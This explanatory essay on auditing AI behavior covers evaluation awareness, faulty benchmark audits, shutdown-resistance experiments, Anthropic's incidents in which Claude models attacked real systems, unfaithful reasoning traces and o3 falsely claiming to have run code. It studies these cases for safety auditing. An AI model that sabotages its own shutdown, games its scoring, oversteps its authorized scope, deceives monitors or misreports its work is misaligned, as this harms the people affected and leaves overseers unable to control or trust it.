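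The method works only if every kind of case in the target population had some chance of entering the log. If the company also expects Portuguese users and the log has no Portuguese conversations, p_g is zero, the weight is undefined, and the log provides no estimate for Portuguese. If a third of the users will write in each language, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 3%, if the model never fails in Portuguese, to 36%, if it always does. To narrow that range, the auditor has to assume that the model behaves in Portuguese roughly as it does in French, which the auditor can't check from the log.

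The logged cases in each group must also resemble the target cases in that group. The file of complaints fails this condition because customers' decisions to complain depended on the failures. Weighting by language or type of job wouldn't fix this. To correct the file, the auditor would need to know how often customers complain about misreported jobs and about honest ones. If those rates are 50% and 1%, the file's 50 transcripts of misreported jobs and 99 of honest ones represent 100 and 9,900 jobs, which gives the true misreporting rate of 1%.

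Auditors can also skew a sample on purpose to catch rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future studies could sample riskier conversations more heavily, then weight the results to correct for the skew. This would help find rare failures in known kinds of conversation, but not failures that depend on a new tool, since older conversations contain no examples of its use.

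### Checking a predicted rate against later use

Williams and colleagues tested how well old conversations predict a new model's behavior. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the replies. After the new model's release, they applied the same graders to its real conversations. Across 60 comparisons, covering 20 kinds of misbehavior and three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

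The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between their test environment and the real product. They calculate that the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold if the environment had matched the product perfectly.

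They also compared their forecasts with the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, which needs only the old model's records. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but no more accurate on average. Its advantage was clearer in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half, and it was more accurate in 8 of those. Old records were therefore a good guide where little had changed, but an auditor couldn't have told from them which categories would change.

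For the typical category, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one deployment and the next, although OpenAI was also updating system prompts in those months. An auditor should therefore give the dates a rate covers, even for a single model.

The search for new kinds of misbehavior found none in GPT-5.4 and had a detection limit of about 0.003%. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004% for the roughly 700,000 replies in the sample. The researchers' limit is higher because they assumed their search would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

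Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Given two models, the method correctly predicted which would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider would still need access to the new model to write the replies.

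These results come from a developer's study of its own models. The researchers revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but before looking at the actual rates.

### How far wording moves the answer

Test prompts often share a template, and a different template can give a very different rate of the behavior. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much an assertive framing sways models' answers about African-language content. The effect was 42.5 percentage points with one wording of the prompt, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. In a check with prompts in Twi, a Ghanaian language, Qwen3-8B chose the suggested answer in 34 of 48 cases (70.8%) before the prompts were paraphrased and in 2 of 48 (4.2%) afterward.

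Repeating a prompt doesn't expose this problem. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose 20 genes from a fixed set of experimental results. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they got the same prompt, but their lists for two similar prompts had little in common. An auditor who gets the same answer ten times out of ten has learned only how stable the answer is for that wording.

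Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), models stood in for the participants in human experiments. Rewording the instructions moved the scores by at most 13.3 points. Changing the amount of information about each simulated person had a larger effect. Because the effect of rewording ranges from a few points to most of the scale, auditors have no standard correction to apply.

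If every run in a file used the same template, the file covers only one wording, and the auditor should report the rate for that wording only. Logs of real use are better for estimating a rate across wordings, because a random sample of users' conversations includes their different phrasings in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

### Test records and evaluation awareness

A model may also detect that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The test records would then not represent its behavior in normal use, however many there were.

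Tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the transcripts contained the cues, but not that the tested model noticed them while answering.

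Reasoning traces give more direct evidence. In alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception or cheating, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the test. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, and the rate in the simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that.

A trace that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model treated the prompt like any other, which is a reason not to discard the runs that mention a test and trust the rest. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of six open models that separates prompts mentioning a real user from prompts mentioning an AI evaluator. They then tested whether it also separates benchmark questions from real chats. At each model's best layer, it ranked a random pair of one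 question and one chat correctly more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of awareness, and whether a reply gave one was almost unrelated to the internal measure, with a correlation below 0.19. An auditor who has only the text can't make the internal measurement, because it requires the model's activations.

The internal measure is open to interpretation, because benchmark questions look different from chats and a model may represent that difference without representing that it is being tested. But Heidari and colleagues found that pushing the activations in the test-like direction made three of the four models they tried mention testing more often, so the direction has some connection with awareness of being tested.

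Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the conflicting results. When Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about testing in models' reasoning, the models changed how often they took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues tried something similar with open models and found small effects at most. Abdelnabi and Salem found effects that differed between models in both size and direction. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed remarks about testing in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave. An auditor may reasonably suspect that a test record understates misbehavior, but can't assume this for every model or calculate the size of the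 understatement.

Critics conclude that such tests can't support claims about rates. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass rate and treat it as a calibrated probability, ignoring how severe the failures are.

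The developers accept part of this criticism. Williams and colleagues write that most evaluations before release provide little evidence of how often a model will misbehave in use, because the prompts are too narrow, unrepresentative and recognizable. They still consider such tests crucial for severe failures that ordinary conversations would rarely trigger. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents simulation as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This defense holds for claims about what a model can be brought to do, since one genuine failure in an artificial test is enough to show that, but the share of failures in such a test doesn't measure how often the model fails in normal use.

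### When new queries mislead

Re-querying a model, the remedy proposed in the skeptical argument about records, can go wrong too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined perturbation audits, in which auditors edit a benchmark's questions and check whether the score changes only when it should. The score should stay the same when a question is reworded but usually change when its meaning is reversed. They audited five safety benchmarks with two small open models and recorded their own mistakes, which they sorted into five kinds.

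In one case, a program was supposed to change the labels of the answer options, but the scoring program built its prompts with separate code that ignored the change. For two benchmarks, every "edited" prompt was identical to the original. An auditor who saw only the stable scores would have concluded that the labels didn't matter to the model.

Another mistake was that the extraction program recognized only 44% of one model's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, and marked the rest as wrong. An edit that changed the style of the answers also changed how many the program recognized, so the score shifted even when the model's choices stayed the same.

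The scoring could be wrong. On a test of stereotypes, the program counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a score of 0.99 wrongly looked like near-perfect fairness. In another benchmark, the program searched the model's 50 most likely tokens for two possible answers, usually found neither, and defaulted to the more common label. The researchers had introduced this fault while repairing an earlier one, and they found it only by inspecting the stored token probabilities.

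The fourth kind of mistake is getting the margin of error wrong by treating an edited question and its original as separate samples when they are paired. The fifth is misinterpreting a result. One model's answers didn't change at all when the researchers swapped the social groups in a bias test. That could mean the model was fair, but its accuracy was 34% on questions with three options, so it may have been guessing.

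Li and colleagues propose six checks for such audits. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but none could have, because the researchers hadn't fully implemented two of the checks. The result therefore doesn't show that the benchmarks are invalid. A single self-audit also can't establish how common these faults are, but it does show that they happen and that the final numbers can look normal even when they do.

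This weakens the case for trusting any re-query over any record. Still, an auditor who has the model can fix a faulty re-query and run it again, whereas nobody can add a missing condition to an old log. Re-queries also need good records, because the auditor has to compare the exact prompts and raw outputs to catch faults like these. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity benchmarks, separates finding a fault from measuring its effect. Stored files may be enough to find the fault, but measuring its effect may be impossible if nobody can reconstruct the original settings.

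### Automated auditors with earlier transcripts

Old transcripts might help someone design better tests, even if they can't establish a rate. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tried this with Petri, a tool in which one model acts as the auditor. The auditor invents a scenario and plays the user and the software tools to try to bring out a certain behavior in the target model. Other models then score the target's behavior from 1 to 10. The researchers gave some auditors transcripts of the same target on a related benchmark, marked to show which contained the behavior. They gave others an unrelated codebase to make their scenarios more realistic.

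The clearest differences were in reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. The table shows the average scores, nearly all based on 20 audits each.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | With codebase | With transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
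| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The transcripts appeared to help a great deal, but the auditors that received them also received the abstract of the benchmark's paper. When Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, most of the improvement remained. The auditors had apparently learned more from a short description of how models cheat on impossible tasks than from examples of this target cheating. The improvement disappeared when the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking. Neither the transcripts nor the codebase had a consistent effect for sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user) or for compliance with harmful instructions.

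The researchers tried only one simple way of presenting transcripts, and they still expect that better ones could help a capable auditor. The spread in the table matters more to anyone reading stored audit results, because Grok 4.5's average score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1 depending on which model audited it and what material that auditor had. The scores describe how far an auditor got in scenarios it had invented. Those scenarios are not a sample from any population of real jobs, so reweighting the scores cannot produce a rate of behavior.

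## Why the model acted: varied conditions and recorded reasoning

An auditor can learn from a rate how often a behavior occurs, but not what causes it. Suppose two companies give the same repair to agents that run on different models. Each tells its agent to finish the repair, and to stop if a shutdown notice arrives. The notice arrives halfway through. Both agents write "I still have to finish the repair", disable the shutdown script and carry on, and their transcripts are identical. If the companies had also told the agents that the notice takes priority over the repair, the first agent would have stopped, but the second would still have disabled the script.

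An auditor can't tell these agents apart by reading their transcripts, because the transcripts are identical. The companies would still want to know which agent they have, because the first can solve its problem by adding a sentence to the instructions, while the second has an agent that it can't reliably turn off.

As with the line about the 48 tests, more logs of the same kind can't identify the cause, because the effect of the instruction is a difference between two probabilities:

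effect = P(disables script | original instruction) − P(disables script | clearer instruction)

Suppose both agents disable the script in 80% of runs under the original instruction. A thousand logs would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Under the clearer instruction, the rate might be 0% for the first agent and 78% for the second, which would make the effect 80 points for the first and 2 for the second. Measuring those rates requires running the agents under the clearer instruction.

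### Palisade's shutdown tests

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) of Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave models simple math problems and told them partway through that their computer would shut down. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs.

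The researchers hypothesized that the models in these transcripts were trying to preserve themselves, but wrote that they couldn't say for certain why the models acted as they did. They then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models, all from OpenAI, still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

Commenters on the first results had objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allows the shutdown can't finish its task. Palisade tested this with four clearer wordings. In the mildest, it told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", and in the strongest it added that this instruction took priority over all others. Sabotage became less frequent, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often disabled the script. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47%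 of runs even when told to allow it with the task unfinished.

Two further changes increased the sabotage, but their effects are harder to interpret. The first was moving the permission to shut down into the developer's part of the prompt, even though OpenAI trains its models to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's. The second was warning the model that it would never run again after the shutdown. The second result fits self-preservation, but Schlatter and colleagues thought the warning so unrealistic that the models had probably recognized it as fiction. The warning may therefore have changed both the stakes and how real the situation seemed.

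### Google DeepMind's re-run

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports a second investigation, mainly of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers rebuilt the test from Palisade's published transcripts before Palisade shared its code with them, and they checked that their version produced similar behavior. In this version, the model gets each problem by running a command called next_task and has to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a notice that running the command again will shut the machine down, so a model that complies can't submit its answers.

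The researchers first read the reasoning traces. In the runs where Gemini was warned about the shutdown and still didn't comply, it always wrote that it had to complete its main task or at least save its progress. This suggested that it was unclear to the model which instruction took priority. They tested this idea by changing the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, running each version 1,000 times.

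| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs of the clarified instructions, with or without the threat of replacement. They also complied every time when the shutdown came after the task. Each of the last three versions had 1,000 runs with no non-compliance, so by the rule of three the rate of non-compliance is below about 0.3% for each.

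Google DeepMind counted every action except running the command at once as non-compliance, including attempts to submit the answers early or look at a file. The 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Gemini's perfect record with an advance instruction in Palisade's tests and its 84% compliance in Google DeepMind's.

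The clarified instructions gave the shutdown priority and also told the model to keep running the command, because Gemini had sometimes stopped without running anything, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from the second instruction. The last row of the table is a cleaner comparison because the researchers kept the original instructions and removed only the conflict.

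The traces also contained a rival explanation, as they often included remarks about whether the notice was part of Gemini's puzzle. A classifier, checked by people on a sample, found such remarks in 33% of the non-compliant runs without the advance instruction and in 89% of those with it. The researchers varied the instructions and the timing but had no condition that removed this suspicion, so its effect on the model's behavior is less certain.

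### What the re-run left open

Palisade's clearer wordings had reduced the sabotage without ending it. Google DeepMind's researchers tried those wordings in their own environment and also found them less effective than the ones they had written themselves, which suggests that much of the discrepancy between the two groups' results came from the wording. The researchers concluded that the results counted against a strong drive for self-preservation but left room for a mild preference, and that the setting was too noisy to measure one.

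Ambiguous instructions may not be why models disabled the shutdown script, since they still did so under Palisade's strongest wording, which leaves little doubt about which instruction comes first. In a comment on the post by Schlatter and colleagues, a reader proposed that these models act as if a program were going to grade them, because that is how developers train them to solve problems. The reader rewrote the prompt to say that the shutdown earned points. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never avoided the shutdown, and codex-mini did so once. Adding a warning that the model would never run again raised the count to at most two. The reader had tuned the prompt on o4-mini and codex-mini, so the zero for o3 is the most convincing of these results.

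A critic of Google DeepMind's account argued that the models had noticed that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, but had given this less weight than a clear order. One of the researchers replied that following instructions and aiming to finish the current task were enough to explain the data. They agreed about the experiment but disagreed about whether a model that concludes anew in each task that it should stay on is as dangerous as one with a lasting drive to survive.

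The re-run couldn't settle this, because an action can have more than one cause. A model may disable a script both because it is trying to finish and because it had no clear enough instruction to stop, and removing either condition would change the outcome. Another commenter suggested creating the conflicting goal through training instead of an instruction and checking whether the resistance persists. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, from a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues more generally that evidence about what a model will try to do requires an account of how it makes decisions.

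### The access that METR asked for

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) observes that when researchers have looked further into alarming behavior by models, they have largely found benign explanations. Such follow-up usually requires access to the model. On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for investigations after incidents, according to its *Updates*. In The Decoder's summary, METR called for investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They should also have complete transcripts or the original environments, permission to interview staff, and the ability to search the training data with classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents had occurred in training. For deeper investigations, METR suggested ablations, in which developers train a model without part of the data and observe how it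 behaves.

Wijk and colleagues had only some of this access at OpenAI. METR has since started an inquiry at Anthropic, where four Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on September 9, 2026, in its own assessment of the incidents.

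| Access in METR's proposal | At OpenAI | Announced for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models involved | Not the main model | Not mentioned |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, from one week | Yes, including other periods |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Yes, and staff may share confidential information |
| Searching the training data | Origins in training were out of scope | Not mentioned |

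METR may also be able to run the models, since Anthropic describes the access as wide-ranging and gives transcripts and staff as examples, but the announcement doesn't confirm this. The first term was eight weeks and extendable, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. METR had listed no report on these incidents by November 23. Its November 5 study of Anthropic is separate from the inquiry into incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

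For now, the experiments on these models come from Anthropic. The company published the transcript that worried it most, from Claude Mythos 5, but few outsiders can repeat the experiments because Anthropic limits access to that model.

### Testing reasoning traces with planted hints

If nobody can run the model again, the reasoning trace is the most tempting evidence of why it acted. Researchers test how far to trust such traces by introducing a known cause of the model's behavior and checking whether the trace includes it.

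*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 mention in their reasoning traces the hints that change their answers. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a user's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If a model answers B without the hint and C when the hint points to C, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful trace should mention it. Answers also change by chance, so the researchers corrected for this using how often the model switched to an option the hint hadn't pointed to.

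Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used the hint, and R1 in 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space. In those traces, the models typically worked through the question and arrived at the hinted answer as if by their own reasoning.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in environments where a flaw in the scoring let it earn points for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six environments it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of its traces.

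These figures don't give an error rate for every trace. A model can use a hint to a multiple-choice question without writing anything about it, whereas an agent that has to plan an attack over several hundred steps probably needs to write down much of the plan. The experiments do show that a cause can influence an answer without appearing in the trace. But they depended on also asking the question without the hint, and a stored answer doesn't include that comparison.

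### Resampling from inside a trace

*Thought Branches* (2025), by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, tests the influence of sentences within a trace, whereas a planted hint tests a cause outside it. The researchers keep a trace up to and including a chosen sentence and let the model write the rest many times. They then repeat this from just before the sentence, so that the model writes a different one, and compare how often the two sets of continuations end in the action. If a model writes "I must avoid being replaced" and then blackmails someone, but blackmails just as often when it writes a different sentence at that point, the original sentence had little influence.

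A sentence that matters can look unimportant when it is removed, because the model may return to the same idea two sentences later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until similar content no longer reappeared. Some planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

In one test of the method, a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Sentences about self-preservation in the transcripts had only a small effect on whether it did so, although a reader would naturally have taken them for the motive.

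The researchers also found that sentences a person writes into a trace have small and unstable effects compared with sentences the model produces itself. A weak result from an inserted sentence may therefore show only that the model didn't treat the sentence as its own. They also found that hints the model never mentioned had many small influences on the wording of the trace, which continued after the hint was removed. An unfaithful trace can therefore carry the effect of a hint without any sentence revealing it.

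### An explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In the shutdown tests, further experiments made a sinister explanation less likely. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning, so it appeared that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation.

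Six weeks later, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a company's database.

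Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each tool call from this incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but the accumulated text of the run changed how the model interpreted it.

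The researchers then edited the transcript at chosen points and let the model continue. At one point, just before the model committed to uploading the package, they added signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates. This raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of continuations either way. If belief in a simulation had been driving the attack, weakening the stated belief should have reduced the attacks.

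The model's belief about whether the host was live still had some influence on its actions. When the edited output stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do it. The innocent explanation in the trace was therefore partly right, since the model mostly stopped when it had no doubt that the host was live. The explanation omitted how readily the model proceeded when it had any doubt.

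The model was also more likely to stop if it had been warned recently. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of continuations that began right after the reminder, 55% of those that began one turn later, and 40% of those that began three turns later. It never stopped without the reminder.

A second model, which Anthropic uses only for research, had broken into several systems and then withdrawn when it recognized the name of a real company. An auditor who read only the transcript might have concluded that this model reliably backs off from real targets. Anthropic resampled from the point where the model recognized the name and counted how often it backed off within ten actions.

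| Change to the transcript | Continuations in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details altered to look fake | 0% |
| Neutral sentence placed in its reasoning | 14% |
| Statement in its reasoning that the target was simulated | 0% |
| Statement in its reasoning that the target was real | 100% |

The recorded withdrawal was therefore rare, although evidence that the company was real did contribute to it. The neutral sentence raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so inserting text may have an effect by itself, and an auditor should compare the rates for the other inserted statements with 14%. Stopping within ten actions is also a narrow measure, because a model with a small chance of stopping at each step may well stop later.

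### Earlier text and later choices

All these continuations started from a transcript that already contained hours of the model's own work, so Anthropic cautions that some of the misbehavior may have just continued what came before. Anthropic used language models to grade the results, and it trusts differences between conditions more than individual percentages.

Another incident shows how much a replay's starting point matters. In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript, the model went on to attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers first edited its notes to warn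 that it might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when given explicit evidence that the developers were real.

The same warning therefore appears to have a strong or weak effect depending on when the model receives it. An auditor who tested it only in the middle of the attack would have concluded that the model was almost indifferent to harming people, while one who tested it only at the beginning would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

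Researchers can also hold the transcript fixed and change the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in replays from the same point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time. This suggests that the attack depended a great deal on the model itself. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the other models continued from notes Mythos 5 had written and might never have reached that point by themselves.

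Running the whole test again avoids inherited text, but the new run can't safely use real targets as the first one did. Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

### Monitoring reasoning in late 2026

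Developers also check reasoning traces for misbehavior, usually using another model. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the transcripts of its three main incidents. The monitors caught two but missed the PyPI attack, because the monitor accepted the explanation in Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated and no harm was occurring. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught these behaviors reliably.

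OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026, is harder to monitor. Auditors therefore shouldn't assume that a detection rate measured on an older model holds for a newer one. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools they use to observe their models as critical to security, because models have begun to cover up evidence of misbehavior.

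### Incriminating and innocent traces

Suppose an auditor initially thinks it equally likely that a hidden answer key did or didn't cause an answer. Suppose also that a model has a 25% chance of mentioning a key it used, the figure Chen and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an assumed 1% chance of claiming to have used one when it didn't. If the key is mentioned in the trace, the likelihood ratio is 25 to 1, and the probability that the key caused the answer rises from 50% to about 96%. If it isn't mentioned, the ratio is 75 to 99, and the probability falls only to about 43%.

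An incriminating trace is therefore strong evidence, provided that the model rarely incriminates itself falsely, while an innocent trace is weak evidence. The 1% figure is an assumption, and an auditor would need to measure the actual rate for the model and the kind of task. The rate may be much higher when a model suspects a test and goes along with the scenario, as Gemini sometimes appeared to do in the shutdown setting.

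An incriminating trace is also stronger evidence of what an agent planned than of why it acted. If an agent writes that it will disable the shutdown script in order to finish, and the next tool call disables it, the trace shows that the agent had formed the plan before it acted. A log written by something other than the agent can confirm the action. The motive, "in order to finish", is less certain, because *Thought Branches* found in experiments that a stated motive can have little influence on the action it accompanies. The motives that Wijk and colleagues read in the traces of the agents that attacked Hugging Face are uncertain for the same reason.

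To treat an innocent-looking trace as evidence of innocence, an auditor needs tests, in similar cases, of how often the model's trace reveals the behavior. If tests had shown that the model mentions a hidden key in 95% of the cases where it uses one, a trace that didn't mention the key would lower the probability that the model used it from 50% to about 5%. Few models have such a figure for the behavior in question, and the percentages above give an auditor no reason to assume one that high.

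### What a fixed record can show about causes

When nobody can run the model, the order of events still excludes some causes, because a cause can't come after its effect. Anthropic's research model worked on its assigned target until the environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model began searching for other systems only after that, and it broke into one some 300 actions later. Losing the target could have led to the attack, but the idea that the model had already abandoned its assignment doesn't fit this sequence. The sequence alone can't prove that the loss was the cause, so Anthropic obtained better evidence by offering the model a way to end a broken task without penalty. The model took it every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

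Records may also contain an accidental experiment, which lets an auditor test a possible cause without running the agent again. Suppose the billing agent's instructions normally include a deadline, but a fault in the harness dropped it from 200 of 400 jobs. The agent misreported its tests in 12 jobs with the deadline (6%) and 3 without it (1.5%). The difference is 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 8.2. If the fault affected jobs at random, the deadline probably caused some of the false reports.

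How much the comparison shows depends on why the fault affected some jobs and not others. If it occurred only at night, when the company runs its easiest repairs, the difference could come from the difficulty of the work. The auditor can read the harness's code to find out what triggered the fault. The auditor can also compare the two groups on everything in the record, such as the length of the code and the number of tests, though they may still differ in ways that weren't recorded.

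Many sets of runs that look like experiments do not vary exactly one condition. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. An auditor could check whether the intended methods failed more often in those nine runs than in the other 34, but the runs would also differ in what the model had tried, which partly determines whether a method fails. Other sets have no variation to compare, such as the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

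Records are often most useful for ruling out explanations. Opus 4.7 correctly wrote that the company it was targeting was real, which rules out the explanation that it mistook the company for a simulation. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the company had the same name as its fictional target. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 wrote early on that a feature of the site "smells like the REAL internet", and then that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong. This rules out the explanation that it carried out the attack because it never considered that the site might be real, although the transcript doesn't show how seriously it took that possibility.

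An auditor can identify a cause by elimination only if they have thought of every serious explanation and the records rule out all but one. In the shutdown tests, a transcript that contains the notice rules out the possibility that the model never received it. The model may still have acted out of self-preservation, a wish to finish the task, or a suspicion that the notice was part of the puzzle.

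## What a model says it did

A model's stated motive is hard to check, because often the only record of it is the model's own words. An auditor can test many of a model's statements about what it did and how the software around it works. If an agent writes that it ran the billing tests, a log that the agent did not write may show whether a test program started. If it writes that a deleted file is gone for good, the auditor can try to restore the file.

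### Lies, confabulations and accurate summaries

An accurate summary correctly restates facts in the model's input. A confabulation is a plausible account the model gives without access to the facts. A lie contradicts something the model had in its input and had registered as true. The difference affects how to fix the problem, because giving an agent the missing information may stop it from confabulating but won't stop it from contradicting information it already has.

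An agent's report that "all 48 tests pass" can be a confabulation even if all 48 tests did pass. This can happen when the harness cuts off the test output before the results, so the agent never sees them. If the agent's input contained "3 tests failed", the agent may have lied or may have misread a long output.

It is therefore easier to rule out a lie than to prove one. An auditor can rule one out by showing that the information never reached the model, but proof usually requires a reasoning trace in which the model writes the true version before it gives the false one. Halstead and Westover found such a case when they asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to look for factors of 6,340,427. The model concluded that the number was prime, although it is 1,861 × 3,407. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model had skipped steps the instructions required, but it then told the user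 that it had carried them out.

Halstead and Westover picked this example because it was so blatant. Given the same prompt, the model consistently failed to find the factors but often assured the user that it had skipped nothing. Unless a trace reveals which, those assurances could be lies or confabulations. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that AI agents rarely state openly that they intend to lie. More often, they make false statements so clearly self-serving that people would object to them whether or not they were deliberate.

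### Code that o3 could not run

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published a study of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model often claimed to have run code to get its answer, although the researchers had given it no tool for running code. In some conversations, it claimed to have used its own laptop. In one conversation, it presented a long number as prime and described the test it claimed to have run. When the user objected that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error.

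An auditor could refute these claims using only a record of the tools that the harness offered in the conversation, because a model with no code tool can't have run code.

Transluce suggested that the follow-up answers might partly result from how the software handles reasoning traces. The software removes o3's reasoning from earlier turns before the model generates its next reply. A user who asks how the model found a number may therefore be asking about text that is no longer in its input. The model can respond that it lacks this information, or it can confabulate a plausible method. Before relying on a model's account of an earlier step, an auditor should check that the step was still in the input when the model generated the account.

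### The rollback that Replit's agent called impossible

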